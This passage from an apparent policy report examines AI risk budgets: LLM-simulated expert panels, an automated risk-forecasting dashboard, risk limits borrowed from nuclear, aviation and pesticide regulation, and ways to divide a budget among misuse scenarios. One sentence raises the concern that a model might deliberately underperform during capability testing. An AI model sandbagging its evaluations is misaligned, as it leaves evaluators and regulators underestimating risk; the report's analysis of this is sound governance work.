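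Nobody can observe the true probability of most attacks, so the researchers tested the panels by hiding one AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark and asking them to predict it from the other agents' results. Predictions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real rates on three benchmarks and were off by about five percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

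When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. They treat the drop as support for the method, because a reliable estimator should do worse with less evidence. It also shows how much the panels' estimates depended on information about named models, and a developer setting a threshold for a future model has no track record to give them. Predicting benchmark scores is also much easier than predicting what criminals would do with the model.

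The ranges were less reliable than the central estimates. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals. Using them in a Monte Carlo simulation would make the total look more certain than it should.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the Cybench pilot, the two human groups' estimates were 16.6 points apart on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were 5 points from the higher group's, while Opus 4.1's were nearly 13 points away and mostly above them. In the ransomware study, both models' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities and further away for counts. For highly capable AI, Opus 4.1 predicted a larger increase in the number of gangs and attacks than the human panel did. The low estimates in the December study may therefore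 be specific to the model that Murray and colleagues used, and a different model could produce overestimates.

In the third study, on sea level, both models' median estimates of the ice sheets' contribution for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, the models' estimates were closest to people's on questions near a known baseline and diverged as the questions moved further from it. A company has to set thresholds for abilities that no model has yet, where the models' estimates are least dependable.

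A simulated panel is most useful for finding faults in the questions. Both models at first estimated ransoms below the baseline. The briefing listed an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that the victim pays, and the models' written reasoning showed that most personas had multiplied the two to get $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran it again, which could have taken weeks with a human panel. GPT-5.1's new answers were within 6% of the human median.

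### An automated risk dashboard

Language models can also estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, without a chain of steps. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of such forecasts. Each week, four leading models search the web, read sources, and submit probabilities with short explanations, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

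At launch, the models were asked about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, with AI as the immediate cause. The institute had asked a panel of human experts a similar question a few months earlier.

| Catastrophe occurs by | AIRO median | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. If a regulator had set a limit of 5%, the median would be above the limit, but the lowest forecast would be well below it.

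AIRO also includes a conditional forecast, in which the models predict the best score any AI will have on a general capability index six months later. They then estimate the risk if the score is higher than they expect. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, their estimate of the risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Biosecurity experts answered a similar question about the virology test, but nobody can tell from a general index which ability creates the danger, so a company could not use the forecast to set separate thresholds for cyberattacks and biology.

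The institute's main evidence for trusting the forecasts is that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. That is a strong result for questions whose answers can already be checked, but it is little evidence of how well a model can forecast an event in 2050.

### How many opinions a panel of models holds

Five personas produce five numbers, but they all come from one model with the same training. If the errors of n panellists have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their mean is about as reliable as the mean of

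n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions of the same quality. With a correlation of 0.8, five personas are worth 1.2 opinions, and a hundred are still worth less than 1.25. Four different models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6.

Nobody has measured these correlations for catastrophic risks, but Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the answers differ. In the ransomware study's first round, estimates from different personas of the same model differed by 2.4 points, while estimates from the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points. After the personas read the summary of one another's arguments, the first gap shrank to 0.5 points and the second to 4.4. In the Cybench pilot, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the average by only two or three points. Personas vary the wording and emphasis somewhat, but most of the disagreement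 comes from using different models.

Different models can make the same error. When the ransom question was unclear, four of the five personas on each model made the same multiplication, even though two rival companies had built the models. AIRO takes only one model from each family, but two of its first four came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Those four models' estimates for 2050 spanned a fivefold range, which shows that the models are not copies of one another but not whether they share an error, such as one caused by a gap in the published literature they all learned from.

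Human experts also share literature, and people in the Cybench groups converged quickly once they started talking. But an analyst can add another fifty language-model personas in minutes, and the range around the average will shrink as if fifty new people had agreed. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the disagreement between different models and by the answers given before any discussion.

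A mixed panel should therefore count all the personas of one model as a single member. Suppose nine people give the same estimate and five personas of one model give an estimate 70% lower. The mean drops by 25% if all 14 answers count equally, but by 7% if the five personas count as one member.

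## How large the total risk budget should be

Suppose every member of a panel agrees that releasing a model would add ten expected deaths a year. One member would accept this for a model that speeds up medical research, while another would not accept any deaths among people who never use the model. They differ only in their values, and expertise in viruses or computer networks doesn't give an expert's values extra weight. Facts still matter in setting the budget, especially what the model is good for and how much it would cost to make it safer.

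### Limits borrowed from other industries

The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, set its safety goals by comparing reactors with everyday dangers. For an average person near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. If other accidents kill five in every 10,000 people a year, the accident goal is a risk of at most five in ten million a year. The comparison makes the goals easy to explain, but choosing 0.1% rather than, say, 1% was a value judgement. The goals were a policy statement, not a regulation, but they influenced the guidelines for deciding when existing plants must make safety improvements.

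We can see what this goal and the two British nuclear limits would mean for AI by treating all AI as a single nuclear plant with the whole world living next to it.

| Limit | Yearly risk of death for one person | Expected deaths if 8 billion people bore it |
|---|---|---|
| US accident goal | 0.5 in a million | 4,000 |
| British, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| British, unacceptable | 100 in a million | 800,000 |

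Righetti's central values imply that AI help for lone bioterrorists would add about 24,000 expected deaths a year, or an annual risk of three in a million for each person. That is six times the American goal. It is far below the level that the British regulator calls unacceptable, but within the middle band, where operators have to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The two nuclear precedents therefore lead to different conclusions about the same estimate. Both were also written for the limited number of people who live near a reactor, and a tiny risk to each person adds up to thousands of deaths when everyone is exposed.

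Aviation's limit is even harder to transfer to AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours into one per 114,155 years of continuous flying. If a billion people each used AI for an hour a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours of use would allow one every day.

### Costs, laws and public opinion

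Cost-benefit analysis avoids borrowed numbers by accepting a risk whenever the benefits exceed the harm. In the invented hospital example, public release of the model added $14 million of harm a year and release to vetted users added $7 million. Suppose public release is worth $40 million a year to customers and vetted release $30 million. Public release then has the larger net benefit, $26 million compared with $23 million, although its harm exceeds the tolerance of $10 million. Compared with vetted release, it gives customers $10 million more in benefits but does $7 million more harm to hospitals.

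Cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on the number of deaths a developer could justify. At Righetti's $8.75 million per life, 24,000 deaths a year cost $210 billion, and a developer that expects its models to add $1 trillion a year to the economy could justify almost five times as many. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider the method poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty and to harms that are hard to price. It is more useful for choosing between safeguards once someone has set a limit.

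The $1 billion figure in the American state laws needs a probability before it can serve as a budget. A 1% yearly chance of that much damage is an expected harm of $10 million a year, while a 10% chance is $100 million.

Analysts could ask the public directly how much risk it would tolerate, or infer this from the risks people take in daily life, such as driving. Such inferences are unreliable because a driver chooses the risk and benefits from the journey, whereas a patient in a hospital under attack neither chooses the risk nor benefits from it. A consultation could instead describe a particular benefit, a particular harm and the people who would suffer it, and ask whether the trade-off is acceptable.

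### Two ways to write the limit

Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, prefer to state a risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, with severity in dollars or deaths. Where severity is hard to measure, they suggest describing a harmful scenario in words and limiting its probability. Their example is a yearly chance of at most 10% that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

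The described scenario is easier to agree on, but its risk can't be added to other risks. "Damage" could mean an hour without power in one town or a month without it across a region. If the first costs $5 million and the second $20 billion, a 10% chance of damage means an expected harm of $500,000 in the first case and $2 billion in the second. The period matters too, since a 10% chance every year amounts to about a 65% chance over ten years.

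Campos and colleagues illustrate a numerical budget with a limit on the chance of a given amount of damage in a year, which does not limit expected harm (probability multiplied by damage). Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of $100 million in damage, which multiplies out to $1 million. A model that reliably did $50 million of damage every year would stay within that limit, because it would never reach $100 million, yet its expected harm would be fifty times as high. A budget that has to be divided among scenarios should limit expected harm, because expected harms can be added together. A separate limit can cover the probability of very large losses.

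### What companies state

No major developer had published a tolerance in either numerical form by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. No company combined a probability with a severity or documented how it had decided what risk to accept.

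Some companies specified a level of harm but not the probability of it they would accept. xAI's level was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SaferAI produced both the review and the standard behind it, so a company that rejects numerical tolerances was bound to score badly. But anyone can check the frameworks for the missing probabilities, regardless of the scoring.

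A framework can also contain precise numbers that are not risk limits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Both numbers describe behaviour in a test, and converting either into a probability of harm would require a risk model.

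The criticism continued in 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argued that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a review of five frameworks, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further by asking developers to estimate the total risk to society, including the chance that they overlook a dangerous ability, and to stop if the risk exceeds the expected benefits.

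### One model, one company or all AI

A budget for each model is the easiest to apply, because a company can check it before a release without knowing anything about its rivals. But the total risk allowed grows with every release, so a company that splits one large upgrade into five small ones gets five budgets instead of one.

A budget for each company closes that loophole, but the total harm allowed still grows with the number of companies. If each of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed were allowed to add $100 million of harm a year, together they could add $1.2 billion. Only a budget for all AI limits the total harm to the public, but it is the hardest to run because somebody has to divide it among competitors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025) notes that companies' incompatible approaches make it difficult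 to see the overall risk or how much each developer contributes.

Suppose society will accept $100 million a year of added harm from all AI, and each company considers a model acceptable if it adds no more than $10 million. Twenty models come out one after another, and each adds $8 million to the existing harm. Every model passes, but the thirteenth brings the total to $104 million, which is over society's limit, and all twenty together add $160 million.

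Let R₀ be the yearly harm without AI and Rₖ the yearly harm once k models are available. Then

R₂₀ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₂₀ − R₁₉)

Each company checks one bracket on the right, and nobody checks the total on the left. The sum is exact even if criminals switch between models, because each bracket counts only the harm that a model adds to a world that already has the earlier ones. Measuring every model against a world without AI would reveal the breach at the thirteenth release, but those measurements can't be added up, because they count the same harm repeatedly. They also don't show who is responsible. Blocking the thirteenth model would only bring the total down to $96 million, and its maker could fairly point out that it added no more harm than the first.

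### Total risk and added risk

Counting only added risk makes sense when crime or disease would do harm anyway, but it becomes a problem when the baseline includes other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and warned against drifting towards one that includes the most dangerous models already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope, since models without adequate safeguards are already widespread and almost any model looks acceptable beside them.

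*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks took competitors' models into account. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned that if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards on their own models may do little to reduce the total risk. OpenAI added that it would still keep its protections stronger than the rival's and would publicly acknowledge any change.

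The argument works only under conditions that are hard to verify. A company has to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival's safeguards work, although companies often struggle to judge their own models and safeguards. The risk must not grow with the number of users, which is unlikely for harms such as bad medical advice. Criminals must also not be able to achieve more by combining the two models than with either alone. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would relax an airline's safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

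European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. This rule works well when a new train replaces an old one, but a new AI model can be used alongside older ones, which may stay available indefinitely if their weights are public.

Added risk can also look small because other developers are reckless. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with three to ten leading developers, the risk one of them adds should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replied with an example of three developers and an independent probability of 80% for each. If that is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of them it would still be 96%, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The commenter's arithmetic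 is sound, but it strengthens the case for a common limit, because each developer seems to add less risk the more reckless the others are.

A regulator can use both the total risk from all AI, to decide when to act, and the risk each model adds, to decide which models to restrict. It should measure both against the risk at a fixed date or in a world without AI, so that the baseline doesn't rise with every release.

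### Who should decide

Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Until then, they think companies should consult the public and regulators, publish their own tolerances, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader group of experts. Researchers at GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford invited 379 people in September and October 2024, and the 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

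| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The rejection of companies acting alone fits the participants' worry about conflicts of interest, which scored 1.54, the second-highest rating in the survey. They wanted input from academics (1.43) more than from the people most affected (1.04) or the general public (0.66). Some participants doubted that the public has enough technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ask the public how likely a novice is to grow a virus, but it is a weak reason to exclude them from deciding how many deaths to accept in return for a new technology.

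The experts gave little guidance on how large the budget should be. As a basis for risk thresholds, they scored expert opinion at 0.63, other industries' limits at 0.61, cost-benefit analysis at 0.59 and the risks people accept in everyday life at −0.02. They agreed that thresholds from other industries may not suit AI (0.82), and were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00).

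Survey participants outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (0.70), but those in the private sector were neutral (−0.08). The companies that would have to work backwards from harm to capability may be the least convinced by the method. Only about a fifth of the participants who gave their sector worked in the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Schuett and colleagues also caution that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable by asking so much about them.

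### What a single number hides

A budget of $10 million a year treats all losses alike. A bank might barely notice losing $10 million, while the same loss spread over a thousand pensioners could leave each of them $10,000 poorer. The people who bear the harm may also get nothing from the model, like the hospitals in the cost-benefit example. Ziosi and colleagues add that some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may not be comparable with deaths or dollars, and that nobody has settled whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Similarly, the survey's participants rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67) and wanted separate ones for different kinds of harm (1.22).

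But a company that states no number still decides who bears the harm. As Campos and colleagues argue, it implicitly sets a tolerance whenever it chooses its safeguards, and most outsiders can't tell what that tolerance is. If it releases the hospital model to the public without naming a limit, the hospitals still lose $14 million a year, and they have no figure to dispute. Stelling and colleagues argue that when a company publishes its tolerance, outsiders can compare it with the next version and see whether the company has weakened it.

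The objection is a good reason to publish more than one number. The NRC's accident goal protects people who live near a reactor, whose risk would barely show in a national average. An AI budget could likewise combine a total with a limit on the harm to any one group. In the hospital example, a regulator might accept $10 million of harm a year overall but no more than $1 million for rural hospitals, which have less money for security and whose patients have nowhere else to go.

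## Dividing the budget among scenarios

A regulator that will accept $1 billion a year of added expected harm from AI still has to decide how much of it may come from ransomware and how much from biological attacks. Otherwise the analysts working on each scenario have no limit to compare their estimates with, and each could treat the whole budget as available. Each scenario therefore gets a share, and the regulator keeps a reserve for scenarios that nobody has modelled. Together they may not exceed the total:

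b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ + r ≤ B

B is the total budget, each b is one scenario's share, and r is the reserve. In an invented example, the regulator keeps 20% of its $1 billion budget in reserve, leaving $800 million to divide among ransomware, sabotage of the power grid and a biological attack.

### What adds up and what doesn't

Expected harms add up exactly, however the scenarios are connected:

E[H₁ + H₂] = E[H₁] + E[H₂]

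Suppose ransomware and grid sabotage each have a 1% chance per year of doing $10 billion of damage. Each has an expected harm of $100 million per year, and together they have $200 million. The total is the same whether the attacks are unrelated or always happen together because both require criminals to steal a particular model. A regulator who budgets in expected harm therefore doesn't need to estimate how the scenarios are related. This saves a lot of work, since ten quantities have 45 pairwise correlations, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out.

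Analysts still have to count each loss only once and account for how one scenario affects another. If a ransomware attack on hospitals would kill more people during an epidemic, the extra deaths have to be included in the estimate for either the attack or the epidemic, but not both.

Connections between scenarios do change the chance of very large losses. The chance of both attacks in the same year is 0.01% if they are unrelated and 1% if they always occur together. A $20 billion loss is therefore a hundred times as likely when they occur together, even though the expected harm is the same. A separate limit on very large losses has to account for these connections.

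For probabilities, the sum of the separate chances is an upper limit on the chance that at least one catastrophe happens:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

If two attacks each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the sum of their chances is 2%. The chance of at least one attack is 1.99% if they are independent, 1% if they always happen together, and 2% if they never happen in the same year. A regulator who wants to keep the yearly chance of any catastrophe to 2% can safely allow each scenario 1%, though this may be stricter than necessary.

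Adding up the 90th percentile losses of separate scenarios can give a figure that is too low or too high for the 90th percentile of their total. The 90th percentile of a year's losses is the amount that losses don't exceed in nine years out of ten. Suppose two unrelated scenarios each have an 8% chance of costing $1 billion in a year and otherwise cost nothing. The 90th percentile of each is zero, but the chance that at least one happens is about 15%, so the 90th percentile of the total is $1 billion. If each chance is 12% instead, the two 90th percentiles are $1 billion each and sum to $2 billion, but the 90th percentile of the total is still $1 billion.

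The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to add high-end figures in much this way. To estimate a person's short-term pesticide exposure, it generally took the 99.9th percentile of exposure from food and added upper estimates for drinking water and home use. The EPA's *General Principles For Performing Aggregate Exposure And Risk Assessments* (2001) recommended instead simulating many individuals, where the data allowed, and keeping each person's food, water and home exposures consistent in time and place. Analysts of AI risk can similarly run Monte Carlo simulations, add up the harm from all the scenarios within each run, and take the 90th percentile of the totals. All the scenarios in a run must be based on the same AI model and the same state of the world.

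Errors in the estimates can also share a cause. Murray and colleagues warn that the estimates for every scenario will be too low if testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities or the model deliberately underperforms. In the example, a reserve of $200 million would cover a shared error of 25% on the $800 million but leave nothing for scenarios that nobody modelled.

### Four rules for dividing

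Suppose releasing a new model without safeguards would add $4 billion a year of expected harm from ransomware, $2 billion from grid sabotage and $2 billion from biological attacks. The developer must cut the total to $800 million a year. Each tenfold cut costs $10 million a year for ransomware, $10 million for sabotage and $20 million for biological attacks. The table compares four ways of dividing the $800 million, with all amounts in millions of dollars a year.

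| Rule | Ransomware | Grid sabotage | Biology | Cost of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 267 | 267 | 267 | 38 |
| In proportion to present risk | 400 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Extra strictness for the largest harms | 267 | 267 | 67 | 50 |
| Least total cost | 200 | 200 | 400 | 37 |

Dividing the budget equally among scenarios requires no estimates of risk or cost, so a company has less to dispute or manipulate. But each scenario's share depends on how many scenarios the analysts happened to write.

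If the budget is divided in proportion to each scenario's present risk, every scenario's risk must be cut by the same percentage, in this case 90%. The scenario that is already the most dangerous therefore gets the largest allowance. This method also gives a company a reason to overstate the harm in any scenario where it wants a larger allowance.

If a regulator thinks one disaster that kills 10,000 people is worse than 10,000 separate deaths, it can be stricter about the most severe scenarios by multiplying their expected harm by a weight before counting it against the budget. The choice of weight is a value judgement, like the choice of the total budget. In the table, biological harm has a weight of four, so an equal share of $267 million allows only $67 million of actual expected harm. This reduces the expected harm that the three scenarios together may add from $800 million to $600 million.

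### Deriving the least-cost shares

The last rule chooses the shares that make safeguards as cheap as possible overall. Let uᵢ be the harm that scenario i would add without safeguards, and kᵢ the cost of each tenfold cut. Getting from uᵢ down to the share bᵢ then costs

Cᵢ = kᵢ × log₁₀(uᵢ / bᵢ)

Raising the share by a dollar saves about kᵢ / (bᵢ ln 10). If a dollar saves more in one scenario than in another, the regulator can lower the total cost by moving it to the first. The saving per dollar shrinks as a share grows, so these moves eventually stop paying. At that point, kᵢ / bᵢ is the same for every scenario, and the shares are proportional to the costs:

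bᵢ = (B − r) × kᵢ / (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

With costs in the ratio 1:1:2, the shares are $200 million, $200 million and $400 million.

The formula does not depend on uᵢ, the harm without safeguards. Ransomware starts with twice as much added harm as sabotage but gets the same share, because a tenfold cut costs the same in both. The formula assumes that every scenario starts above its share. A scenario that starts below its share needs no safeguards, and the regulator can divide the unused part among the others.

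The least-cost shares save only about $1 million, or roughly 3%, compared with equal shares. Costs have to differ much more for the savings to be large. If each tenfold cut in biological harm cost $200 million, the least-cost rule would give biology $727 million of the risk budget and save more than a third. When costs differ moderately, a regulator might reasonably prefer a rule that is harder to manipulate, because companies know what their safeguards cost and regulators mostly don't. A company that claimed a cost of $60 million per tenfold cut for biology, when the true figure was $20 million, would raise biology's share from $400 million to $600 million.

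The rule also allows the most harm where protection is most expensive, which may seem unfair to the people exposed. A regulator can make it stricter by dividing each least-cost share by the scenario's weight. A weight of four would reduce the biology share from $400 million to $100 million.

The assumption that every tenfold cut costs the same is plausible if safeguards come in layers that each stop 90% of what gets past the previous one. If removing a dollar of harm instead cost a fixed amount in each scenario, the cheapest solution would be to remove all the harm from the cheaper scenarios and leave the whole $800 million in the most expensive one. Many safeguards also protect against several scenarios. Checking users' identities might reduce all three kinds of attack, so its cost can't be assigned to just one. The developer then has to find the cheapest combination of safeguards that keeps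 the total within the budget, and that combination determines each scenario's share.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours began as a share of a larger total. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's guidance for aircraft makers, traces the limit to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that all system faults together should cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight-hours.

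Analysing every hazard to show that the sum was below this limit proved impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of system failure that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

The aviation approach used the causes of past accidents to set a limit for system faults as a whole, then divided that limit equally among the failures. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because aircraft built to them have been acceptably safe in service. The FAA also says the numbers are not targets for the accident rate.

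The result depends on the assumption that an aircraft has at most 100 such failures. An aircraft with 40 can use at most 40% of the intended total, which leaves an unplanned reserve of 60%. An aircraft with 200 could reach twice the intended total even if every failure stays within its limit.

Even if the different failures are connected, their total chance can't exceed the sum of their limits. Connections between the events that together cause a single failure are more dangerous. Suppose an aircraft loses control only when two hydraulic systems fail. Multiplying the two small probabilities would give a result that is far too low if one fire could destroy both systems. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as fires, bird strikes and maintenance errors.

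The FAA also rejects any design in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. If experience shows that a failure can occur, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough for the design to be approved. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed combined absolute requirements with limits on probability, and they recommend the same for AI. A regulator could, for example, require that no single jailbreak give access to instructions for a biological weapon, regardless of how much of the biology share remains.

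Aviation's count is harder to copy for AI. An aircraft maker can list its aircraft's systems and work out how each might fail, but people can use a general-purpose AI model in ways its developer never considered. Nobody has a basis for assuming that 100 scenarios, or any other number, would cover all those uses.

### The pesticide "risk cup" and the size of the reserve

American pesticide regulation has a more explicit reserve. Until the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, the EPA judged exposure to a pesticide from food, drinking water and home use separately. The Act required the agency to judge them together. The EPA's *Agency Actions under the Requirements of the Food Quality Protection Act* (1997) described the total as a "risk cup". A full cup is the amount of a pesticide that a person could take in every day for 70 years without significant risk of a chronic illness other than cancer.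 Each use of the pesticide adds to the cup. Once the cup is full, the EPA can't approve new uses until the manufacturer reduces the risk or supplies data showing that it is lower than the agency assumed.

The EPA had little information about exposure from sources other than food, so it generally set aside 5% to 20% of the risk cup for them. The share depended on how toxic the pesticide was, how easily it moved through soil and how long it lasted. Washington State University's *Pesticide Tolerances and the Risk Cup* gives the EPA's estimated split as 80% for food, 10% for water and 10% for home use. Manufacturers could replace the assumed figures with measurements, which gave them a reason to collect data.

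The fixed reserve for drinking water lasted less than a year. According to the EPA's *Factoring drinking water exposure into tolerance decisions*, measurements showed that 10% would be too little for some pesticides. Raising it to 20% would have been needlessly strict for many others and still too little for some. The agency also admitted that it had neither data nor scientific principles to support the figure. In November 1997, it began using simple models to make a high estimate of each pesticide's level in water, and compared this with the allowed exposure that remained after counting food. At least half of the pesticides passed this check without further study. For the rest, the agency looked for measurements from rivers and wells.

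A 20% reserve for AI would have the same weakness. It would be large enough only if unmodelled scenarios added at most a quarter as much harm as the modelled ones ($200 million against $800 million). If the modelled scenarios covered half of the added harm, the reserve would have to be 50%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports a concern among workshop participants that many current methods give only a lower bound on total risk, because they model a small part of what could happen. A lower bound can help a company compare safeguards, but to keep total harm within a limit, the company needs an estimate that errs on the high side.

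Regulators could use the EPA's later approach by making a rough, deliberately high estimate of the risk from each neglected type of attack and studying in detail only those whose estimates don't fit in the remaining budget. But the EPA had more than 20 years of research on how pesticides move through soil and water, and comparable knowledge of AI misuse doesn't exist. Regulators also can't estimate the risk of an attack nobody has thought of. They still need to hold some of the budget in reserve, and the percentage they choose will be partly a guess.

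The risk cup limits each person's exposure to one pesticide, so low exposure in one town can't offset high exposure in another. An AI budget that limits total expected harm does allow such offsetting, unless the regulator adds limits for particular groups.

### Budgets for the parts of an AI system

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, proposed a different kind of division. Their framework would monitor an AI system continually while people use it, estimate the risk from its datasets, hardware and models, and adjust these parts when the risk becomes too high. Each part has its own budget:

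B = B(datasets) + B(hardware) + B(models)

These budgets don't correspond to threat scenarios, because a single biological attack could depend on dangerous training data, enough computing power and a capable model. Its expected harm would then come partly from all three. Banerjee and Raju divide the total approximately and don't claim that each part causes a separate amount of risk. Any harm the division misses must also fit within the budget. If the parts add up to $790 million but the division misses $30 million, the total is $820 million, which exceeds a budget of $800 million.

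Banerjee and Raju's framework also distinguishes keeping the total within its limit from keeping every part within its own limit, which matters for scenarios too. Suppose ransomware and grid sabotage each get $200 million of an $800 million budget, and biology gets $400 million. If a model adds $100 million of harm from ransomware, $90 million from grid sabotage and $600 million from biology, the total of $790 million is within the limit, but biology is $200 million over its share. Banerjee and Raju aim for the stricter condition, keeping every part within its budget for a set period with at least a chosen probability.

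The proposal takes the budgets as given and acknowledges that someone with knowledge of the field would have to set them. Its guarantees that a system will stay within budget also depend on accurate risk estimates, which are hard to make for rare harms. The proposal is therefore more useful for monitoring a division of the budget than for choosing one.

### When one ability uses up several shares

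A model that is better at finding software flaws could help both ransomware gangs and saboteurs. Abilities also tend to improve together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that is good at writing malicious software and therefore likely to be good at avoiding detection. One improvement can thus use up part of the risk budget for each of several scenarios.

This is compatible with the adding-up constraint if analysts estimate every scenario for the whole model, but not if they test one ability at a time and assume that the others stay the same. In the hospital example, the rise in attempts and the rise in the success rate together added $14 million, and a company that approved each rise separately would have missed $3 million of that.

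Fixed shares can also stop a model long before the total budget runs out. Suppose a new model adds $210 million of harm from ransomware but only $50 million from each of the other two scenarios. It exceeds the $200 million ransomware share, even though its total of $310 million is less than half of the $800 million budget. For scenarios that depend on the same ability, a single share covering their combined harm would work better. Cyber and biological attacks depend on more distinct skills, so separate shares make more sense for them.

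### Splitting a scenario to get a larger share

If each scenario gets an equal share of the budget, whoever writes the scenarios can change the limits without changing any estimate of harm. In the example, if analysts split ransomware into attacks on small firms and attacks on large firms, there are four scenarios with $200 million each. The combined allowance for ransomware rises from $267 million to $400 million, while grid sabotage and biology fall from $267 million to $200 million each.

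Dividing the budget equally among scenarios can favour some threats even when nobody intends to manipulate the result. Two of the nine cyber scenarios written for SaferAI involve ransomware and two involve attacks on electricity utilities, so that analysts can compare victims of different sizes. Only one involves invoice fraud, committed by a lone amateur. Equal shares would give ransomware and attacks on utilities each twice the allowance of invoice fraud because of how the research was designed.

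Splitting a scenario in two doesn't change its total share of the budget when shares are proportional to present risk, because the two halves contain the same total harm as the whole. With least-cost shares, this holds only if analysts also split the cost. Suppose they split ransomware into attacks on small firms and attacks on large firms, and the same $10 million safeguard protects both. The total ransomware allowance rises from $200 million to $320 million if they assign the full $10 million to each half, but stays at $200 million if they assign $5 million to each.

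A regulator can prevent most of this by dividing the budget among broad domains before anyone writes detailed scenarios. Any share given to a new scenario then comes only from its own domain's budget. The domains still need fixed boundaries, or a company could argue that a new kind of cyberattack deserves its own domain.

### Trading shares to permit a release

Suppose the expected harm from a company's new model is $200 million over the biology share of the budget but $210 million under the two cyber shares combined. The company could ask to move $200 million from cyber to biology. Total expected harm would stay within the limit, and refusing might keep a useful model off the market because of an arbitrary division.

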